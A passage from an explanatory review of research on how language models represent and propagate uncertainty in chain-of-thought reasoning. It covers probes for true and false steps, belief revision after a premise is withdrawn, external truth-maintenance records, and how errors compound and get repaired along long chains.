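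Incorrect chains generally had higher uncertainty throughout, and it declined less over the chain. This pattern predicts failure, but it doesn't show that the uncertainty reflects a weak step. A hard problem could both raise uncertainty from the first line and make a wrong answer more likely, in which case the classifier would be detecting difficulty. The classifier reached an AUROC of up to 0.801 from the first 300 tokens alone, which fits that explanation, although small models' solutions to GSM8K problems are often not much longer than that.

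In one of the paper's examples, Qwen 3 had to say how much more likely one result of rolling a die was than another, with probabilities of 50% and 25%. It considered both the difference and the ratio, then chose the ratio and answered 200% instead of 25%. When it chose, the uncertainty signal rose to about 2.4 times the average of the surrounding text. But the signal had many other peaks, and the largest came at breaks in the layout, such as the heading before the final answer. Someone who didn't already know where the mistake was couldn't have found it from the peaks.

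On the sensitivity measure, the steps of incorrect chains looked less familiar from training than those of correct chains, but wrong answers looked more familiar than right ones. Grünefeld and colleagues suggest that the models reached familiar wrong answers through poorly supported steps. If so, measuring only confidence in the answer would miss those steps.

### Probes for true and false steps

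Chen, Hu and Hong (2026), in *Deep Hidden Cognition Facilitates Reliable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested whether activations can be used to distinguish true reasoning steps from false ones. Each example had a question, the reasoning so far, and a true or false next step. They trained a separate probe on each attention head (a part of a layer that brings in information from earlier tokens). Probes on the best heads classified the steps with up to 85% accuracy, and most of the sensitive heads were in the middle layers. Picking the best of so many heads probably inflates the figure a little.

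In one example, the reasoning has established that coral consists of tiny polyps. The next step has two versions, one saying that the polyps catch plankton with their tentacles and the other that they photosynthesise. A probe could tell these apart by recognising the false statement about coral, without detecting whether the step follows from the earlier ones. A probe that detects truth rather than support should approve the last step of the chain about Einstein's death, because 1955 is the right year.

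Chen and colleagues then combined the most sensitive heads into a single confidence score. They checked its calibration on direct answers to questions, not on reasoning steps. With LLaMA2-13B, an old model, the score's expected calibration error was between 0.018 and 0.037 on four question sets, compared with 0.178 to 0.254 for the confidence the model stated in words. This comparison favors the score, because it was trained on labelled answers and the stated confidence had no such training. The score is meant to pick out false steps, but using it to help choose among candidate steps raised the same model's average accuracy on five question sets only modestly, from 57.2% to 58.7%.

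An experiment in *Exploring belief states in LLM chains of thought* found little evidence of a running belief about the final answer. It used 500 two-option questions and Gemma-3-27B, whose chains averaged 260 tokens. The probes' accuracy stayed near chance until about the last 40 tokens and matched the model's own only in the last 10. The write-up concludes that the model mainly works out its answer at the end, by looking back over the text.

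The probes may have been too weak, though. Each one read the activations at only a single token, and 500 questions are few for training a probe on vectors of about 5,000 numbers. Scalena and colleagues forced models to answer early and found that a later Gemma model usually settled on its answer within the first quarter of its reasoning. The models and tasks differ, but a model may well be able to produce an answer that can't be read from any single token's activations.

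In *Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning*, Kim, Falet and colleagues (2025) got information about steps without a probe. They labeled every step of a finished chain "true" or "false" and calculated the probability that the model would write those labels followed by the correct answer. Their search flips one label at a time. It keeps every flip that raises this probability and, on average, half of the flips that halve it.

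On ProntoQA, the labels found this way matched the true ones 91 to 96% of the time for four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. Prompting the models to judge the steps produced matches only 38 to 69% of the time, so the models' probabilities contained information that direct questions didn't elicit. The advantage was much smaller on GSM8K. The search also needs the correct answer, which a model doesn't have while solving a problem. Kim and colleagues used the labels to train a version that works without it.

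### A hidden Markov model of step correctness

Scoring each step separately doesn't measure how reliable the whole chain is, so several methods combine the scores. In *Probabilistic Chain-of-Thought*, Saravanakumar, Wesenie and colleagues use a *hidden Markov model*, which describes a sequence of states that can't be observed directly. Each state depends only on the one before it and produces a noisy signal. Here the hidden state is whether the reasoning is correct at a given step, and the signal is a confidence score.

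Some invented numbers show how it works. A correct step leads to another correct step 90% of the time, and a wrong step leads to a correct one 5% of the time. Correct steps get a high score 80% of the time, and wrong steps get one 40% of the time. Let *p* be the probability that the previous step was correct. Before the new score arrives, the probability that the next step is correct is

*r* = 0.9 × *p* + 0.05 × (1 − *p*)

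This is the earlier formula for a single link, with *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.05. Bayes' rule then takes account of the score. After a high score, the probability becomes

0.8 × *r* / (0.8 × *r* + 0.4 × (1 − *r*))

After a low score, 0.2 and 0.6 replace 0.8 and 0.4.

Suppose the first step has a 90% chance of being correct before it is scored. If it scores low, that probability falls to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.06), or 75%. The second step's probability before scoring is then 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.05 × 0.25, or about 69%, and a high score raises it to 81%. If both steps had scored high, the second step's probability would be 92%. The second step's score is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from doubt about the first.

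The method also uses later scores to revise its estimates for earlier steps. The high score at step 2 is more likely if step 1 was correct, so the probability that step 1 was correct rises from 75% to 84%.

Saravanakumar and colleagues call the effect of an early error on later steps "sequential contamination". They report that their method reduced expected calibration error on MATH and GSM8K by 76% compared with the best simpler rule. It also improved accuracy by 14.7 percentage points when the model could use twice as many tokens and reconsider doubtful steps.

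The method depends on wrong steps getting lower scores than correct ones. If both got high scores equally often, the probability in the example would fall from 90% to 82% to 74% whatever the steps contained, and the method would only be counting steps. Long chains fail more often, so counting alone could account for some of the improvement in calibration. The backward pass is risky for the same reason. Theron's small models stayed confident after a mistake, and with a model like that, confident later steps would wrongly restore trust in the faulty step.

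The Markov assumption also treats each step as depending on the one just before it, rather than on the steps it actually uses. If step 40 uses only step 3, a mistake at step 39 shouldn't count against step 40, but in this model it does.

### The uncertainty an agent inherits

An agent picks one of two web searches at random. It always opens page A after one search and page B after the other, so its measured uncertainty is zero when it opens a page. But at the start of the task, both pages are equally likely, so the choice of page carries 1 bit of uncertainty, all of which comes from the choice of search.

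Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, separate these two sources. For a task *x* and a decision *y*ₜ at step *t*,

H(*y*ₜ | *x*) = H(*y*ₜ | *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁, *x*) + Σ I(*y*ₜ ; *y*ᵢ | *y*ᵢ₊₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁, *x*)

The first term is the uncertainty left once all earlier decisions are fixed. The sum runs over those earlier decisions, and I is *mutual information*, the amount by which learning one decision reduces uncertainty about another. In the example, the first term is 0 and the second is 1 bit. If the agent opened page A after either search, the second term would also be 0, because the page wouldn't depend on the search.

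Calculating the inherited uncertainty exactly would mean exploring every path the agent might have taken. UProp instead samples several possible decisions at each step, follows one, and estimates the inherited uncertainty from how much the others differ from it. Duan and colleagues report AUROC gains of 2.3 to 11% over methods that add up single-step uncertainties, on tasks that included operating a computer and answering questions with Wikipedia.

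In the formula for the shortcut estimate, the probability of the later decision cancels out, so the result depends only on how varied the earlier alternatives were. An agent that would open page A after either search gets the same inherited uncertainty as one whose choice of page depends entirely on the search. The estimate therefore doesn't measure how much the later step depends on the earlier one, which the exact quantity was meant to capture. Like any measure of variability, it also gives a low uncertainty score to an agent that makes the same mistake every time.

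### Running averages forget early doubts

Mao and Venkat (2026), in *Recurrent Confidence Chain*, wanted to stop confident late steps from hiding doubtful early ones. Their method gives each step a confidence *q*, an average of token probabilities that uses the model's attention to filter out irrelevant tokens. It then updates a running total:

*p*ᵢ = δ × *q*ᵢ + (1 − δ) × *p*ᵢ₋₁

The best values of δ were mostly between 0.2 and 0.6. On Chinese university entrance questions in mathematics, the new method gave Qwen3-8B an expected calibration error of 3.6%, compared with 10.1% for the next best method. For Gemma3-12B on questions about cause and effect, an existing method did slightly better.

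The formula is a weighted average, so early doubts fade from it despite its purpose. With δ = 0.4, a first step scored at 0.3 and nine later steps at 0.95 give a final confidence of 0.94. Good average calibration doesn't rule this out, because it doesn't test whether the score stays low after a bad start.

Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MUR*, use the same kind of average for a different purpose. Their method, Momentum Uncertainty, decides which steps deserve extra computation, such as generating several versions and keeping the best. The uncertainty *m* of a step is the average of −log *p* over its tokens, using natural logarithms, and the running total is

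*M*ₜ = α × *M*ₜ₋₁ + (1 − α) × *m*ₜ

With a starting value of zero, this gives step *i* a weight of (1 − α) × αᵗ⁻ⁱ, which shrinks with every later step. The table uses α = 0.9 and compares a chain of routine steps (*m* = 0.1) with one that is routine except for a very uncertain first step (*m* = 2.0).

| Steps so far | Total with a doubtful first step | Total with only routine steps |
|---|---|---|
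| 1 | 0.200 | 0.010 |
| 10 | 0.139 | 0.065 |
| 20 | 0.114 | 0.088 |
| 40 | 0.102 | 0.099 |

By step 40 the two chains are almost indistinguishable, but multiplying step confidences gives a very different result. If the first step has a confidence of 0.6 and the other 39 have 0.99, the chain's confidence is 41%, compared with 67% if the first step also had 0.99. The early doubt lowers the chain's confidence by about two fifths, however long the chain becomes.

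Momentum Uncertainty spends more computation on a step when its uncertainty exceeds the running total by a set margin. Forgetting earlier steps suits this method because the comparison should reflect what has been normal recently, and by step 40 the decision about step 1 is long past. In tests on Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, Yan and colleagues reduced computation by more than 45% on average compared with improving every step, and accuracy rose slightly.

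The total would be a badly misleading measure of support. Step 40 may rest directly on step 1, and the distance between them doesn't make the premise any safer. An early doubt also raises the threshold for extra computation for a while. With a margin of 0.105, step 2 in the routine chain gets extra computation if its uncertainty exceeds 0.115, but after the doubtful first step, the threshold is 0.305. Someone tracking support would instead want more checking of whatever rests on a doubtful premise.

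### Whether the model uses what a probe can read

The fire investigator's handwriting might get shakier in entries the investigator is unsure of. A careful reader could then pick out the doubtful entries, even if the investigator never noticed the change and relied on every entry equally. Similarly, a probe could pick out a model's doubtful steps even if the model relied on every step equally. In *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems*, Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2026) distinguish between whose uncertainty a signal expresses and who acts on it. A probe's output expresses the model's uncertainty, but only the researcher may act on it.

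To test whether a model uses a signal, researchers have to change the signal and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, using reasoning models of 4 to 32 billion parameters. They planted an arithmetic error, such as 3 + 4 = 6, in a model's thinking and let it continue. In one case the thinking ended with a wrong total of $20, but the model then correctly answered $18. On GSM8K problems, three distilled DeepSeek-R1 models recovered silently like this 55 to 78% of the time and corrected the error openly less than 6% of the time. Qwen3-4B corrected it openly 42.7% of the time and silently 20.1%.

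The researchers attribute silent recovery to a hidden ability to detect errors. They found the same pattern on unpublished problems, which counts against memorised answers, and with the question hidden, which counts against the model solving the problem afresh. A simpler possibility is that the model redoes the sum as it writes the answer. It could do this even with the question hidden, because the 3 and the 4 are still in the text, and it would not need a stored signal that the line giving 6 is doubtful.

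To isolate the mechanism, Phan and colleagues computed a *critique vector* by averaging the activations during final answers that followed corrupted thinking and subtracting the average for answers that followed sound thinking. Adding this vector to Qwen3-4B's activations raised recovery from planted errors on GSM8K from 77% to nearly 90%, while subtracting it reduced recovery to just over 50%. These runs used random sampling, and the 77% includes both silent and open recovery. Adding the vector also made the models better at finding mistakes in solutions they were given to check, by about 5 percentage points on one benchmark.

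This is causal evidence, which none of the probe results above provide. Subtracting the vector is more informative than adding it, because it suggests that the models normally rely on something along this direction. But the vector seems to represent a general readiness to object. The tokens most closely associated with it include "Wait", "Nope" and "however", and adding it sometimes led Qwen3-4B to reject correct solutions. Theron's inserted doubts similarly made Llama backtrack about as often after sound steps as after mistakes. To show support tracking, researchers would need to remove the internal sign of doubt about step 3 alone, then check whether the model relied more on step 3 at step 40 and treated its other premises as before.

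Silent recovery is also much rarer when the mistakes are the model's own than when they are planted. On unaltered GSM8K problems, at most 1.9% of all samples had wrong reasoning followed by a right answer. The fairer figure is the share of wrong chains that still led to a right answer, which is about 5 to 11%. Part of the difference arises because errors were often planted in problems the model could already solve, whereas its own mistakes cluster in problems that are hard for it.

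## What happens to a conclusion when its support is withdrawn

Withdrawing a premise tests support tracking more directly than looking for signs of doubt in a model's activations. A model that tracks what a conclusion depends on will drop it when its only support is withdrawn and keep it when enough other support remains. The test needs both cases because handling both reliably requires using the remaining evidence, whereas a model could do well on the first by dropping its answer after any withdrawal, or on the second by always repeating it.

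### Doyle's truth maintenance system

Conventional software could do this in the 1970s. *A Truth Maintenance System* (1979), by the computer scientist Jon Doyle, describes a program that stores each belief with its justifications, the sets of other beliefs that give reason to hold it. A belief is "in" if at least one of its justifications holds, and "out" otherwise. The table applies this to the workshop fire, where the investigator has five beliefs and the witness then withdraws the statement.

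| Belief | Justifications | After the withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| 1. There were sparks from the cable at 9 p.m. | The witness's statement | Out |
| 2. The cable has arc damage | The laboratory's report | In |
| 3. The cable started the fire | Belief 1, or belief 2 | In |
| 4. The fire began at about 9 p.m. | Belief 1 | Out |
| 5. The supplier needs a warning | Belief 3 | In |

The program marks belief 1 as out and looks up the beliefs that list it, which are 3 and 4. Belief 4 has no other justification, so it goes out too. The arc damage still supports belief 3, so belief 3 stays in and the program leaves belief 5 unchanged. If the laboratory later admits that it tested the wrong cable, beliefs 2, 3 and 5 go out in turn.

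Doyle's program also rejects circular support. Suppose someone had recorded the need to warn the supplier as a further reason to blame the cable. Beliefs 3 and 5 could then support each other even after both premises were withdrawn, so the program requires support that leads back to premises without a loop.

A belief that is "out" may still be true, since the witness withdrew the statement about the sparks without denying it. In the AGM theory of belief revision, which Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published in 1985, *contraction* means removing a belief without asserting its negation, and *revision* means adding a new belief and restoring consistency.

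The labels "in" and "out" don't show how strongly a belief is supported. Suppose the sparks multiply the odds that the cable was to blame by 4 and the arc damage multiplies them by 9, independently. Starting from even odds, the two together give 36 to 1, or 97%, and the arc damage alone gives 9 to 1, or 90%. If the sparks are withdrawn, belief 3 stays "in", but the investigator should now hold it less firmly.

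### Priority and score

Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, ran a test of this kind on ten open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, from the Qwen3, Gemma 3, Llama, Mistral and OLMo families. In their simplest task, the model must choose the candidate who has priority or, if nobody has priority, the one with the highest score. Candidate B has priority, and the scores are 7 for A, 9 for B and 5 for C. After the model answers B, the user withdraws the statement "B has priority" and asks again.

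The answer should still be B, because B has the highest score. In the matching case, another candidate has the highest score, so the answer should change. The earlier conversation, including the model's first answer, stays in the context throughout.

They adapted three existing benchmarks in the same way. In bAbI, the model reads short reports of people moving between rooms and has to say where someone is. In FOLIO and ProofWriter, it has to decide whether a statement is true, false or unknown given some premises. The models gave their second answers either directly or after writing a brief reason. The table shows average accuracy across the ten models.

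| Task | First answer | Direct, should stay | Direct, should change | Brief reason, should stay | Brief reason, should change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority | 100% | 46.7% | 93.1% | 74.5% | 91.8% |
| bAbI | 76.1% | 64.5% | 56.4% | 79.8% | 80.1% |
| FOLIO | 63.1% | 30.9% | 81.3% | 53.5% | 80.9% |
| ProofWriter | 52.7% | 28.6% | 42.3% | 41.2% | 58.4% |

The priority task gives the clearest result, because every model could do it before the withdrawal. On ProofWriter the models got barely half of the first answers right, so many of the later errors may have nothing to do with the withdrawal.

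Results varied widely between models around the 46.7% average. Without a written reason, OLMo-3-7B kept the right answer 0.2% of the time and Qwen3-32B kept it 97.8% of the time. Size doesn't fully explain this, since Llama-3.1-8B scored 91.1% and Qwen3-14B scored 17.1%. With a brief reason, Qwen3-14B rose to 97.5%. Two older models, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B, stayed below 15% and OLMo-3-7B reached 60.6%, while the other seven averaged about 95%. Most of the models therefore nearly solved this task with a sentence or two of reasoning, and it would probably be easy for a frontier model.

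A long chain of thought is harder than this setting, where a user named the lost premise and immediately repeated the question, and only one answer depended on that premise. A model that discovers at line 40 of its reasoning that line 3 was unfounded has to find every line in between that used it.

The tasks also differ in what they require. In the priority task, B's score provides another way to reach the same answer. In the bAbI cases where the answer should stay the same, the withdrawn report was never relevant to it, such as a report about another person. FOLIO's 500 test cases come from only 24 original problems, which the researchers multiplied by changing names, reordering premises and negating conclusions, so its averages are less reliable than averages over 500 independent problems would be.

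### A hint that the answer is wrong, or a misread instruction

When people say they are taking back a reason and then repeat their question, they usually expect a different answer. A model trained on human writing might therefore treat the withdrawal as a hint that its earlier answer was wrong. Or it might misread "withdraw B's priority" as meaning that B is no longer an option.

Some of the written reasons fit the misreading. In one case the scores were 701 for U, 774 for X and 837 for S, and the user withdrew S's priority. Two Gemma models correctly wrote that the highest score now decides, but they left S out of the comparison and chose X as having "the highest score at 774". But a model that had taken the hint and ruled out S could have written the same thing as a rationalisation. Park and colleagues also picked this example for its many wrong answers, so it doesn't show how common the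 mistake is.

Models made a different mistake on a ProofWriter case whose premises include that the bald eagle is big, that it is blue, and that if it is big then it is blue. The user withdraws the statement that it is blue, which still follows from the other two. Of five models that gave a reason, three answered "false" and two "unknown". The "false" answers treat a withdrawn claim as a denied one, a confusion that AGM avoids by using separate operations for the two. Llama found the rule but made a logical error by writing that the eagle's being big was "not enough".

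The FOLIO results fit the hint better. In Park and colleagues' illustration, the premises are that every cat is an animal, that Milo is a cat and that Anna is a teacher. Withdrawing the fact about Anna shouldn't affect the conclusion that Milo is an animal. Gemma-3-12B got only 12.2% of cases right when the answer should stay the same, compared with 97.0% when it should change. When the answer should change on FOLIO, the correct new answer is always "unknown", so a model that answered "unknown" whichever premise was withdrawn would produce much the same pattern.

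Neither reading explains bAbI, where direct answers were less accurate when the answer should change. Qwen3-14B scored 88.8% when the location should stay the same and 56.2% when it should change. A model that took every withdrawal as a hint to change its answer should at least have moved away from the old one. Some models may have done so but named the wrong room. The accuracy figures don't separate that error from repeating the old answer. Gemma-3-4B is a clearer exception. On the priority task with a brief reason, it was right 97.5% of the time when the answer should stay the same and 43.2% when it should change.

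Explicit instructions helped only slightly more than general advice to be careful, though they should have cancelled the effect of a withdrawal if it were only a hint. Park and colleagues tried several instructions on five of the models, including "Do not change an answer merely because a withdrawal occurred." On priority cases where the answer should stay, instructions to judge independently raised accuracy by 9.4 points from 54.9%, while the general advice raised it by 7.0 points. Across all four tasks, the most effective instructions, which told models to judge from the remaining evidence, added 3.2 points on average, compared with 1.4 for the general advice. These small differences are approximate because the researchers generated the first answers separately for the runs without instructions.

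Misreading looks like the better explanation on the priority task, while the FOLIO results suggest that models have a cruder habit of falling back on "unknown". Two small changes to the priority task would help distinguish misreading from treating the withdrawal as a hint. If models misread the instruction, adding "all three candidates are still in the running" should fix most errors. If they take the withdrawal as a hint, withdrawing an irrelevant line should also change the answer. Half of the priority examples already contain an unrelated list of numbers that could be used for this.

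### Blocking attention to the evidence

Park and colleagues also tested what information the second answer depends on. In nine of the models, they blocked the last position of the prompt, from which the model predicts the first word of its reply, from attending to either the original evidence or the model's first answer. On priority cases where the answer should stay the same, blocking the evidence lowered accuracy from 51.3% to 39.0%, while blocking the first answer raised it by 0.9 points.

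The average combines opposite effects, so it doesn't show that models are little influenced by what they said before. With the first answer blocked, Qwen3-4B rose from 29.2% to 51.4% and Gemma-3-4B fell from 61.7% to 43.8%. The block is also incomplete, because positions between the evidence and the end of the prompt already contained information from the evidence and could pass it on, and the withdrawn sentence names the earlier choice. The comparison runs used different software and separately generated first answers, so Park and colleagues don't treat the differences as causal effects.

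They also asked the models whether they needed to look at the evidence again. Before any withdrawal, the average share of yes answers was at most 4%, and it rose afterwards. On the three benchmarks, the models answered yes more often when the answer should change, which is weak evidence that they detected whether the lost premise mattered. On the priority task, where the two cases differ only in the scores, the share differed little between them.

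### Training on withdrawals

Fine-tuning worked far better than instructions. Park and colleagues trained a small set of added weights for each of five models on each task, using only the correct final answers. On cases where the answer should stay the same, average accuracy rose by 44.5 points on the priority task, 31.5 on bAbI, 36.1 on FOLIO and 53.2 on ProofWriter. All five models then scored at least 98.8% on the priority task.

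But training on the priority task hardly helped elsewhere. It added 6.0 points on FOLIO, 5.8 on bAbI and 2.0 on ProofWriter, again in cases where the answer should stay the same. Part of the FOLIO gain may come from the models changing their answers less often. Gemma-3-4B gained 23.4 points where the answer should stay the same and lost 12.4 where it should change. Averaged across the five models, the gain was 6.0 points and the loss was 3.6. Llama got worse in both cases.

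The design of the priority task probably explains the poor transfer. After every withdrawal, the correct choice is the candidate with the highest score, whether or not the model chose that candidate before. A model can therefore get every training example right by learning to ignore priority and pick the highest score, which requires no record of what its first answer depended on. Training on examples without such a shortcut would be a fairer test of whether models can learn the skill.

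### Support and resistance to challenge

Even without special training, a model's belief may be easier or harder to dislodge depending on how it fits with the model's other beliefs. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) gives the example of a model that is equally sure that Paris is in France and that Oslo is in Norway. Its belief about Oslo is more fragile because it also finds it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden.

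They measured a belief's stability by conditioning it on each of the other statements that the model doesn't reject. Stability is the share of those statements for which the belief's probability stays above a threshold. They estimated the probabilities by training probes on the activations for sentences of the form "Given x, P".

One study tested 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on city locations, medical uses of drugs and word definitions. It repeatedly challenged each model in conversation and compared how much its beliefs moved. Among beliefs to which a model had given similar probabilities, the less stable ones moved more, on average, in 83.3% of the combinations of model and subject.

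So a belief's probability doesn't fully determine how firmly a model holds it. But a user who disagrees applies pressure without removing a premise, and the stability score doesn't identify which beliefs support which others. A model could have very stable beliefs and still fail the priority task.

### Keeping the record outside the model

If a model can't reliably track what its conclusions depend on, ordinary software can keep the record for it, much as Doyle's program did. *Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for long conversations. A language model translates each message into operations such as observing a fact, proposing a hypothesis, supporting it or abandoning it. A conventional program then updates a map of claims, recording what each one depends on and whether it still stands.

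The program checks a new statement that has a record in the map by following the links back through everything the statement rests on, and accepts the statement only if all of those records still stand. It finds the effects of a withdrawal by following the links in the other direction. Neither check needs a language model, and the second took under half a microsecond in simulated conversations of up to 2,000 turns.

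This design handles alternative support worse than Doyle's. Suppose the investigator blames the cable because of the sparks, and the laboratory later finds arc damage that also supports the claim. The program adds this finding to the existing record, and the check then requires both pieces of evidence to stand, so the extra evidence makes the claim easier to lose. If the witness withdraws the report of sparks, the program flags the claim about the cable as unsupported, even though the arc damage still supports it. The claim survives only if the system has recorded the argument from the arc damage separately, and the warning to the supplier survives only if its links lead to that second record. Such a false alarm may require only a recheck, but most of Park and colleagues' models made the same mistake.

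The published tests wouldn't reveal this problem. In 64 scenarios from a benchmark of investigation files, He and colleagues gave the program the correct links, and it found all 198 steps that depended on a withdrawn one, with no false positives. This was nearly guaranteed, because the benchmark's correct answers are exactly the steps reachable along the links. GPT-4o also got all 64 scenarios right when it was given only the relevant chain, and 61 when it was given the whole file of about 51,000 tokens, so even an old model can easily follow the links once someone has written them out.

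ReviseQA, another benchmark, has a model judge a conclusion again after each of seven edits to the premises. GPT-4o got all seven right in 16.1% of scenarios unaided, 24.2% with ordinary text retrieval and 34.8% with the program's record. But Park and colleagues point out that ReviseQA removes premises only when the answer should change, so it doesn't test cases where a conclusion still holds because other premises support it.

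The largest gains came on streams of facts in which later entries replace 35 to 40% of the earlier ones. On questions that require combining several facts, accuracy rose from 4–13% with retrieval to 64–74%, depending on the model. Most of the gain came from following links between people, places and things to find the relevant facts. With GPT-4o-mini, removing outdated facts raised accuracy from 6.5% to only 22.8%, and following links raised it further to 71.5%. Following links is valuable for memory but has little to do with the support for conclusions.

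The accuracy of the record depends on the language model that writes it. On ReviseQA, GPT-4o registered 4,355 of the 4,361 edits that removed a relevant premise. Natural conversation was harder. In a scripted discussion among three engineers, Claude Sonnet 4, the best model tested, identified exactly the right operations in 63% of messages, even when given definitions, examples and a summary of the current record. A model's own chain of thought might be harder still, because the model often doesn't state which earlier lines a step uses.

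*Truth for Believable AI* (Cochinescu, 2026) describes another external record, a layer that controls how a model expresses and revises its claims. For each claim, the layer stores a confidence and a source type, which can be the model's own knowledge, a retrieved document, an inference or something the user said. It hedges every inferred claim, however high the confidence. It accepts a correction to a stored belief if the belief's confidence is below 0.75 or if a document supports the correction, and it logs every decision.

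The test used a tiny model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, and 60 facts about geography. All 42 of the layer's recorded acknowledgments of a change traced back to a log entry, as the design guarantees. When a correction contradicted a stored belief, the layer accepted 12 of 27 true corrections and 19 of 131 false ones. It was therefore somewhat able to tell true corrections from false ones, but it rejected more than half of the true ones. Much of this ability came from the document store, which covered 34 of the 60 subjects.

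Four of the seven checks that Cochinescu set in advance failed. One of the failed checks required that recording the source type reduce confident falsehoods by at least 2 percentage points, but they fell only from 3.0% to 1.8% of answers.

The layer's main limitation for support tracking is that it records the type of source but not the premises. In the test, it could infer a country's continent from its capital. The stored entry would show that the continent was inferred, but not which capital it was inferred from. If the capital were later corrected, there would be no record that the continent depended on it.

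## How errors grow and are repaired along a chain

A reasoner that can't trace what rested on a false premise has to avoid mistakes or notice them soon afterwards. The simplest model of a long chain considers only the first. Suppose each of *n* steps has the same probability *e* of being wrong, errors are independent, nothing gets repaired, and the answer is right only if every step is right. Then

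P(right answer) = (1 − *e*)ⁿ

With a 1% error rate per step, the chance of success after 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. It falls below half at the 69th step.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, attribute similar assumptions to a 2023 talk by the AI researcher Yann LeCun that included a slide headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". They point out that the formula also gives reason for hope, because a small gain in single-step accuracy can make a model reliable on much longer tasks. Cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.1% moves the halfway point, where the chance of an error-free chain falls to 50%, from 69 steps to 693.

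### Where the simple formula goes wrong

All of its assumptions fail to some degree, but the failure of independence has a fairly small effect. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports an error rate of 3.1% after a correct step and 8.9% after a wrong one. For a given overall error rate, this makes flawless chains slightly more common, because errors cluster in chains that have already failed. If each step's error rate depended only on whether the previous step was correct, the overall rate would be about 3.3%. A hundred steps would then be flawless 4.3% of the time, compared with 3.5% if errors at that rate were independent. *A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) avoids assuming independence by using the chain rule.

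The formula in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) explicitly assumes that the answer is correct if and only if every step is correct. Few written chains meet this condition, because many contain decorative steps like those Zhao and colleagues found. *n* should therefore count only the steps the answer depends on.

Errors can also grow faster than a constant risk per step would predict. In *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models a list of statements such as "a = b" and asked whether two variables were equal. A May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 was wrong about 0.04% of the time when the shortest path between the variables had three links, and 0.78% when it had seven. The error rate roughly doubled with each added link. A constant risk per link would have raised it only to about 0.09%.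 The links may not have become riskier, though, because longer paths are also harder to find among many statements.

On problems with 144 variables, the error rates of two newer reasoning models, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 with thinking on, peaked at about 1%, compared with 3.4% for R1. With thinking off, DeepSeek-V3.2 was wrong 4.4% of the time when the two variables were one link apart, 58% at two links and about 85% at three. Any two variables joined by a path are equal, so it must have answered "no" in most three-link cases rather than guessing.

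### Adding repair to the formula

If a model catches and corrects a share *r* of its mistakes as soon as it makes them, its error rate per step falls from *e* to *e* × (1 − *r*). When *e* is 1%, correcting half of the mistakes raises the chance of success over 100 steps from 37% to 61%, but that chance still falls towards zero as the chain gets longer.

The probability that a chain is on track levels off if the model can go back and correct an old mistake. Suppose a chain that has gone wrong has a 5% chance of getting back on track at each later step. The earlier formula for a single link then applies, with *a* = 0.99 and *b* = 0.05, and the probability settles at 0.05/0.06, or about 83%.

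| What happens to mistakes | On track after 100 steps | On track after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 37% | 0.004% |
| The model repairs half at once | 61% | 0.7% |
| The model repairs 90% at once | 90% | 37% |
| 5% chance of repair at every later step | 83% | 83% |

The last row assumes that a mistake stays equally easy to repair. But a mistake at line 3 can affect more lines as the chain grows, and undoing it at line 80 means finding every affected line. Checking can also do harm, as when Theron's inserted confidence tags led models to abandon sound work. If models did this at an extra 0.5% of steps, the figure in the last row would fall from 83% to 77%.

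### Mistakes that produce more mistakes

If the fire investigator misreads the invoice and names the wrong supplier, the batch number and the list of customers will be wrong too. Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *FoE*, call this pattern a "forest of errors". They had a language model mark every error in a chain of thought. For each error, a model then scored the earlier errors, nearest first, from 1 to 5 on how likely they were to have caused it. The first earlier error to reach a set score became the parent. An error without a parent became the root of a new tree.

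Qwen3-8B's first solutions to problems from AIME 2025, a difficult mathematics competition, had a measured average of 6.9 error trees with 7.1 errors each. On GSM8K, the averages were 1.1 trees with 2.1 errors each. The AIME figures imply roughly 50 errors per solution, which seems too many to take literally. The method also gives each error only one parent and prefers the nearest candidate, so it probably makes the trees look deeper than they are.

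Their correction experiment is better evidence that errors cause other errors. When they corrected only a later error by hand, the earlier error that had caused it kept producing new ones. Correcting the root error greatly slowed the growth in errors, even after it had caused others.

Jiang and colleagues also inserted a prompt telling Qwen3-8B that it had made an error early on. During its first solution, the model fixed the error 67.1% of the time. In another 32.4% of cases it made a "fake correction", rewording the claim but continuing with the same faulty logic and leaving everything that depended on the claim unchanged. Reasoning models often solve a problem and then try it again another way. In these later attempts, 64.2% of the responses were fake corrections and 31.1% were refusals, so fewer than 5% were real corrections.

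In one comparison of five models on two benchmarks, later attempts spoiled a right first answer more often than they corrected a wrong one, for every model and on both benchmarks. The researchers conclude that a model's first solution is usually its best. For Qwen3-32B on AIME 2025, 13.0% of the cases counted went from right to wrong and 7.1% went from wrong to right. These percentages exclude every case in which the first and later solutions were all right, so they don't give the chance that another attempt will ruin a right answer. Models may also make more attempts at harder problems, which would make later solutions look worse.

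### A history full of mistakes

A propagated error follows validly from a false premise, but Sinha and colleagues found that past mistakes can also lead a model to make new ones. They gave models a list of common five-letter words, each with a number. On each turn they named one word, and the model had to add its number to a running total without writing out any reasoning. Nearly all the models were almost always right on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

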